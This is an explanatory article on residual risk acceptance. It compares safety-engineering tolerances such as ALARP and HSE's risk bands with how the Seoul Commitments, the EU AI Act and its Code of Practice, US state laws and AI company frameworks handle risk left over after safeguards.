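# Residual risk acceptance in frontier AI deployment

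## What residual risk acceptance means and where it comes from

Residual risk acceptance is a rule for deciding whether a hazardous system may go into use. The people responsible for the system first set a limit on the risk they will tolerate. They then add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and go ahead only if that risk is below the limit. The rule comes from safety engineering, where versions of it govern factories, nuclear power stations and aircraft. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) adopted a version of it in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

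The rule that risks be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) does not require zero risk, which is possible only by stopping the activity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), teaches new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that harm will sometimes occur even when an employer has done everything the law requires.

### The procedure and its vocabulary

As a procedure, the rule has six steps:

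1. Set the risk tolerance, the limit that residual risk must not exceed.
2. Estimate the inherent risk, which is the risk the system poses before anyone applies safeguards.
3. Add safeguards.
4. Estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
5. Compare the residual risk with the tolerance.
6. Deploy if the residual risk is below the tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 3, or give the system up.

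*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this loop as the most common use of risk limits in other industries. One reason it gives for fixing the limit beforehand is to guard against motivated reasoning. A company that picks its limit after seeing the estimate can always pick one that it meets.

Step 2 shows the developer how much depends on the safeguards, even though only the residual figure enters the comparison. Suppose two machines have the same residual risk, but with the guard off, one is nearly harmless and the other kills whoever touches it. A broken guard matters far more on the second machine, and the developer could not see this from the residual figures alone.

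One form of tolerance is a risk threshold, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Frontier AI companies had mostly written capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Because ability is easier to test than risk, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

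Whoever estimates the risk also has to choose between measuring absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from a system, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. A model that helps forgers no more than existing models do has almost no marginal risk against that baseline, but its absolute risk could still be large.

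Estimates can be wrong and conditions change, so a careful developer leaves a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit. The developer may also have to present others with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) requires operators to produce one for some hazards.

### Whose tolerance counts

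Much of this vocabulary comes from two international standards. They are easy to confuse, but they differ on who decides how much risk is too much.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is general guidance for any organisation on any kind of risk. It defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Each organisation sets its own limit on how much risk to take, using criteria that reflect its values, objectives and resources. It treats a risk, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it further if it isn't. Treatment can mean buying insurance, taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, or "retaining the risk by informed decision". ISO asks the organisation to consider its legal and other obligations and the views of stakeholders, including the people a decision affects. But the organisation isn't bound by those views, so a company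 could follow the guidance and still keep a risk that its neighbours would refuse.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is narrower. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, wrote it for committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The guide's procedure starts with the likely users, the intended use and the misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. Under the guide, designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions.

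Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by what society accepts, but it gives no number and no method for finding out what that is. It also allows other ways to set a tolerable level, including cost effectiveness and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Still, the standard for judging the risk lies outside the company, unlike in ISO 31000.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take their overall structure from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for content, because they see protecting human life as the main objective with frontier AI. They also do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, since neither reduces harm. That seems right. A developer who cites ISO 31000 to justify keeping a residual risk has shown, at most, that the organisation made the decision knowingly.

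### ALARP and the three bands

British law focused instead on how much effort an employer must make. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, concerned Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, who died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway fell on him. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road. An owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what that phrase meant.

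In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time and trouble. The owner has a defence only if they can show that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof therefore lies on whoever runs the risk, and the test favours safety, because a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

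Parliament put the same qualification into the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a duty to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting.

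ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could pass the test if every further safeguard were ruinously expensive. The upper limit came from the nuclear industry. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear stations. Layfield wanted the evaluation to be based on public opinion, and HSE later remarked that this use of the word "tolerable" was new. HSE published the guidelines in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

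The scheme sorts risks into three bands. HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are ones that people regard as trivial in daily life. Between these is the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk in return for a benefit, provided the risk is properly assessed, kept ALARP and reviewed periodically. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", whereas Guide 51 treats the words as synonyms, so readers of a safety policy that uses either word need to check which sense is meant.

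HSE defined the boundaries for risk of death by an individual's chance of dying in a year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The broadly acceptable region begins at 1 in a million for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines for use with common sense.

Staying under the upper limit is not enough to comply with the law. An employer whose workers face a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 is under the limit but may still be breaking the law if there is a further safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. The duty to reduce risk applies even below 1 in a million, though HSE would not usually press for more. HSE says of the upper limits that, in practice, "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both less than a tenth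 of the limit for workers.

Most decisions depend on the ALARP duty instead, and usually on a comparison with established good practice. If a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects the employer to go back to first principles and weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

### A worked example

That weighing is sometimes done with numbers. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor".

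The following case is invented. A plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. A proposed measure would halve that chance for 20 years. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 100 × 20 = 0.1.

At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £200,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator must be willing to spend up to three times that, or £600,000. If the measure costs £400,000, the operator has to buy it, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs twice its benefit. If it costs £5 million, which is 25 times the benefit, the operator can decline.

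The £2 million is a round number; HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million. HSE's figure means an average person would pay about £10 to cut a risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and neither figure is the price of a life.

HSE has no formula for the size of the factor and judges case by case. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 2, the £400,000 measure is exactly at the limit. Discounting future benefits at 1.5% a year, the effective rate in HSE's guidance, reduces the £200,000 benefit to about £172,000. The choice of factor can then decide the outcome, because the measure fails with a factor of 2 but still passes with a factor of 3.

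The accident probability matters more than any of this. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the benefit is ten times larger, the spending ceiling rises to £6 million, and even the £5 million measure becomes compulsory. HSE therefore wants operators to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument that a risk is ALARP.

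### What the aviation and nuclear figures count

Tolerances from different industries look easy to line up, but they count different things.

| Setting | Limit | What it counts | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | One worker's death | HSE |
| UK public, including near nuclear stations | 1 in 10,000 a year | One person's death | HSE |
| UK major industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more people | HSE |
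| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Federal Aviation Administration |

Koessler and colleagues quote the aviation figure from a 1988 document by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, without the accident data behind it. The figure isn't directly comparable with HSE's limit for the public, because it covers an hour of flying and HSE's covers a year of exposure. The aviation number is a hundred thousand times smaller, but an airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year (another invented number) and only just met the aviation limit would have about a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year. The failure could also kill everyone on board, while HSE's figure is for one person.

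The nuclear limits need the same care because sources state them in different units. Koessler and colleagues, citing the Office for Nuclear Regulation, give the current UK figures for the public as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year". HSE's document gives the same two numbers as an individual's risk of death per year. The two units may be roughly equivalent for somebody who lives near one plant, but may not be for somebody who lives near two. The chance of an accident at the plant is a different quantity, and could be much higher if most accidents would kill nobody outside the site.

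HSE took the British numbers largely from risks that people already lived with. According to Risktec, HSE first used 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower as a matter of judgement. It defended 1 in a million by pointing to gas, electricity and air travel, which carry risks of that size or larger, and to a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year.

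The limit for major accidents has a more political origin. It comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. The hypothetical plant above would fall under that limit, at least before any adjustment for its larger death toll, but its operator still had to buy the £400,000 measure.

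So the death statistics behind these limits describe the risks people had put up with in existing industries. Determining whether a particular reactor or chemical plant stays within a limit takes separate evidence about that plant.

Even Britain has not settled who should set the numbers. In November 2025 a taskforce on nuclear regulation argued that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard for tolerable risk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In its March 2026 reply, published in UK Parliament records, the government promised an independent expert panel to review how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. HSE (2025) was also revising its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, with "no intent to change the principles" of the framework.

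## How AI commitments, laws and company policies state the requirement

AI commitments, laws and company policies use a procedure from safety engineering but mostly omit numerical risk limits. The commitments and laws below contain no equivalent of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. They rely on capability thresholds, words such as "acceptable", and duties to explain a decision. They differ on whether a developer needs a limit at all, who sets it, whether anyone could measure a model against it, and what the developer must do when a model exceeds it.

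### The Seoul Commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments on severe risks from frontier AI. In February 2025 the UK government added more organisations to the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each original signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

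The companies' central promise is to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted from the copy in AGORA, 2024, an archive of AI policy documents). They also undertake to monitor how close their models are to those thresholds, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Every signatory therefore has to set its own limit, and it should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

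The companies can choose to define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or the context of deployment. For example, one company could set its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another could set it at a yearly probability of mass death. The only general condition is that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached the threshold.

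Once a model reaches a threshold, the company may keep developing and deploying it only if the company assesses that residual risk would stay below the threshold. If mitigations can't achieve that, the company has promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated those words in its press release.

This pledge is hard to apply to capability thresholds, which companies are free to choose. If a company's threshold is the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, filters may stop almost everyone from getting that help, but the model still has the ability and is therefore over the threshold, however good the filters are. Residual risk can't "stay below" a threshold of that kind. To apply the pledge, the company needs another standard for how much risk may remain with the safeguards on, and the commitments don't separately require one. Most of the later texts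 have the same gap.

The commitments also set no penalty for breaking them and give no outside body the job of judging compliance. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. They can withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, though they should share more detail with trusted actors.

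Governments did intend to help set limits. At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The work would include deciding when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds.

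### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and Article 9(5) is its closest provision to the classic rule. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to reduce both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider should first reduce risk through design, then add controls for whatever it cannot eliminate, and then inform and train the people who deploy the system. Guide 51 sets out nearly the same order.

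The article doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or a method for finding one, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement. A provider that can't meet the requirement can't lawfully put the system on the EU market, but a regulator who disagreed about what is acceptable would find little in the article to support its position.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act would have made providers reduce risks as far as possible. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) called its approach to acceptability unworkable. They urged legislators to adopt amendments that introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations, more stakeholder involvement, and guidance from regulators. The final text requires reduction only "in as far as technically feasible". This is softer than the draft but, on a literal reading, still stricter than ALARP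 because it has no cost test. The plant operator in the earlier worked example could refuse the £5 million measure on cost alone, whereas a provider under Article 9(5) would have to argue that such a measure was not part of "adequate" design.

Technical standards may add more detail, since a provider that follows a harmonised EU standard is presumed to comply. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* argues that further guidance is still needed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, allows more time to write it by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

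### The Code of Practice and its safety margin

Frontier models fall under a different part of the act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must assess and mitigate that risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the act leaves it unclear what this means in practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the vice-chairs for the safety chapter included Ziosi and Anderljung, whose work on risk management appeared earlier. This may explain why the chapter reads so much like a risk management standard.

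Commitment 4 of the Code is the acceptance rule. In the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must do the following for each systemic risk it identifies:

1. Define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, with the option of adding risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
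2. Describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. Justify why using the tiers in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable.
4. Apply the tiers with a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

A company can use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

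Item 3 partly fills the gap in the Seoul text. A signatory can still define its tiers by capabilities, but it must then argue from those capabilities and its safeguards that the risk is acceptable. The argument can be entirely qualitative, because the Code requires the tiers to be measurable but not the remaining risk. It calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, and "moderate" is one of its examples.

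The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that users get around the safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a company decides that a model reaches a tier when it can solve 50% of a set of virology tasks. A new model solves 42%, but with earlier models, better prompting after release raised scores on the same tasks by about 10 points. Without a margin, the company would put the new model below the tier, whereas a 10-point margin would lead it to treat the model as having reached the tier and require the stronger safeguards before release.

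The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk and does not fix its size. In the virology example, a 5-point margin would have reversed the decision. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk. The report must give the margins used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which is roughly a comparison of residual and inherent risk.

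If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must take whatever steps are needed before going ahead. It may have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company then adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. This process is almost the same as the loop in safety engineering, and it also applies to models already in use.

The Code is voluntary, however. Providers can show compliance with the act in other ways, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering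 recalls. So the AI Office can now question a company's acceptance decision, which nobody can do under the Seoul Commitments.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to do this. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter backed a call for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

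### California and New York

American state law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy.

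SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition specifies a severity, but "foreseeable and material" does not specify a likelihood, which a risk threshold also needs. The definition determines which risks a developer's framework must cover, but does not limit how large they can be. A developer could judge that a large catastrophic risk remained after safeguards and still deploy the model, provided its framework allowed that and it made no false statements about the risk.

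The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise limit is much easier for the attorney general to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act went further when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set no numerical limit either, but a court could have decided what was unreasonable, much as the Court of Appeal did with "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and rewrote the bill along the lines of SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large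 developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents promptly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed federal versions of state AI laws. Anthropic's framework, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would add regular reports on a developer's overall risk and reviews by independent evaluators. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Copying the California and New York laws into federal law would extend their disclosure duties nationwide, but would not by itself limit residual risk.

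### What the companies wrote

These laws hold developers to their own frameworks, so what the laws require depends largely on how each company words its framework. Such frameworks date back to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the areas it tracks most closely, such as biological and chemical weapons. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For models that reach Critical, the safeguard requirement begins during development. An internal advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements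 if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. OpenAI has since added safety cases to its process.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company prepares a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". It releases the model externally only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate.

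Both companies are fairly specific about the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, but use only a general word ("sufficiently", "adequate") for the risk that may remain afterwards. These words still impose some constraint, since someone inside the company has to defend the judgement. But an outsider who disagreed would have no stated tolerance to compare it with.

| Text | Limit required | Who sets it | Measurable | If a model exceeds it |
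|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments | Yes, of any kind | Company | A breach should be assessable | Mitigate, or do not develop or deploy |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | "Acceptable" residual risk | Provider in the first instance | No measure given | Provider can't lawfully market the system |
| Code of Practice | Capability tiers and acceptance criteria | Company, which justifies them to the AI Office | Tiers yes, residual risk not necessarily | Withhold, restrict or recall; mitigate and reassess |
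| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Capability thresholds only | Company | Left to the company | Follow the company's own framework |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds | Company | Capabilities by testing, safeguards by judgement | Add safeguards before deployment, or during development |
| Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds | Company | Capabilities by testing, safeguards by judgement | No external release until an internal body accepts the safety case |

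*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from under 10% to about 35%, with a median of about 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers’ best practices would score 54%. Among other gaps, nearly every company lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

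The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document says. They also penalise companies for leaving out numbers that, as Koessler and colleagues warned, nobody can yet estimate reliably. The study's criticism of vagueness is harder to answer, because it found commitments so loosely worded that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. In California, such wording now makes it harder for the attorney general to prove, as the office must, that a developer broke its framework.

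### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed new limits on frontier development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He wrote that no one can reduce AI's risks to zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small".

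"Very small" is an aim, not a limit on acceptable risk. The five principles cover procedure and speed, and the firmest figure in Anthropic's own new measures is 14 days. For that long after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves open what evidence would convince it.

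The lack of a number matters because people disagree about what it would take to make the risk "very small". Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. Lifland read Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. They may disagree about how large the risk is, how much of it is tolerable, or both, and a stated tolerance would help readers tell which.

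In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a way to keep people in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

The post's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Any lab could compute perplexity, which makes it more measurable than "acceptable risk". But it doesn't measure how likely or how severe harm would be. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one ran behind strong safeguards and anyone could download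 the other.

This proposal specifies no risk tolerance either, and it doesn't yet specify a capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. The post suggests only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer at each step, but it can't restrict any lab until someone sets the first limit.

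## Who should set the tolerance and what it should measure

Who sets the limit is a separate question from what it measures. For example, a government could set a capability threshold, and a company could publish a maximum probability of mass death. In practice, most people argue for one of three approaches: a public limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, capability thresholds, or a judgement that weighs risk against benefits and rival developers' actions.

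### Public limits on likelihood and severity

One argument for having public authorities set the tolerance is that a model can harm people who had no say in its deployment. If it helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that food and drug companies can't be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and see little reason to exempt AI companies. They cite Google, which reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do next.

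In a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Newman and colleagues argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set thresholds for intolerable risk. They hesitate to call industry bodies independent because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding. They recommend thresholds in eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, with margins for uncertainty.

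Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a risk threshold. They give two further reasons for stating the limit as a likelihood and severity of harm. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds could unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk. A risk threshold also leaves developers free to choose their safeguards, so the rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

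Regulators in other industries have set risk limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying limits from elsewhere, or comparing costs with benefits. Copying gives little guidance on large accidents, because existing limits differ so much. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that allows a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows only a 1 in 100 billion chance of such an accident, which is 100,000 times stricter.

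In their cost-benefit analysis, maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit to society would justify one expected death, and they used company revenue to estimate the benefit. This method may not work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

The right number also depends on what the limit covers. The US regulator of rocket launches had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. Likewise, an AI limit that covers only biological attacks should be stricter than one that covers every kind of catastrophe. The time period matters too, since a limit on harm within 12 months could exclude harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

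### From a tolerance to something measurable

A developer can't directly test for a yearly probability of catastrophe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes translating the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block, is a proxy for the strength of those safeguards. Once the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level.

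The following example is invented. Without AI, attackers would expect to succeed in a certain kind of attack 0.01 times a year, or once a century. With a new model and no safeguards, they would expect 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. So the model's inherent risk is an extra 0.09 successes a year. The regulator's tolerance is 0.003 extra successes a year. Safeguards that stop 95% of the increase leave

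0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045,

and the model fails. To pass, the safeguards would have to stop about 96.7% of the increase.

The 0.09 comes from the risk indicator. Experts would estimate how much a given score on the hacking tasks adds to attackers' chances, and the developer would then only have to measure the score. The 96.7% is what the safeguards must achieve to match. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and safeguards) determine the third. If safeguards can achieve at most 95%, a model can add at most 0.06 before safeguards, and the developer must hold back anything more dangerous. Campos and colleagues think frontier developers are often in this position, because they have few safeguards against the worst risks and can mainly vary how capable the model is.

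Their example of a tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That looks very loose compared with HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for a major industrial accident, although damage to infrastructure may not kill anyone. They say that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do, developers should write down their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A developer that refuses to name a tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is.

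The main objection to this approach is that the 0.09 is a guess. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare by nature, and nobody understands well why these systems fail. The limit also gives the developer a reason to underestimate the risk. A company that first calculates 0.0045 will be tempted to look for assumptions that give 0.0029.

Koessler and colleagues accept both points and suggest remedies. Regulators could make their own estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. For now, they would let a risk threshold inform a decision without determining it. Crossing the threshold could, for example, require the company to notify a regulator, who might have a veto. This is a sensible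 reply, but a limit that a company can exceed and still go ahead after a discussion is much weaker than the acceptance rule in safety engineering.

There is also the political objection that governments may not publish the limits they set. In October 2026, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* that the US administration had not released its framework for frontier models. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. The argument for letting public authorities set the limit depends on their answering to the people who bear the risk, and it is much weaker if those people can't see the limit.

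### Capability thresholds instead

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, since ability is easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues would derive these thresholds from a risk threshold in four steps:

1. Set the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm. At first it may have to cover only a few important scenarios.
3. Find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold if there were no safeguards. This becomes the capability threshold.
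4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the risk threshold.

In the invented example, the capability threshold would be the score at which an unguarded model adds 0.003 successes a year. The developer could release a model without special safeguards if it scored below the threshold, but would have to apply the safeguards chosen in step 4 if it scored above. American nuclear regulators similarly use overall safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

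The obvious objection is that someone still has to estimate how much harm a given score will lead to, and if that estimate is wrong, every decision based on the threshold is wrong too. The estimate can also go out of date without any change in the model, for instance if more attackers appear or hospitals improve their defences. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed mostly to consider whether an ability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax.

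Still, making the guess earlier has advantages. Campos and colleagues note that a developer can do the risk modelling and set the thresholds before it trains the final model. This gives outsiders time to examine the reasoning and makes the developer commit before it knows the result. Direct risk estimates can then serve as a check when a capability threshold seems misplaced. This approach seems to be the best use of today's evidence, but it depends on someone completing step 1, which most of the company frameworks described earlier omit.

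Governments could set capability thresholds instead of companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal for US federal policy, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The scheme is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, would then check that the safeguards match the risk.

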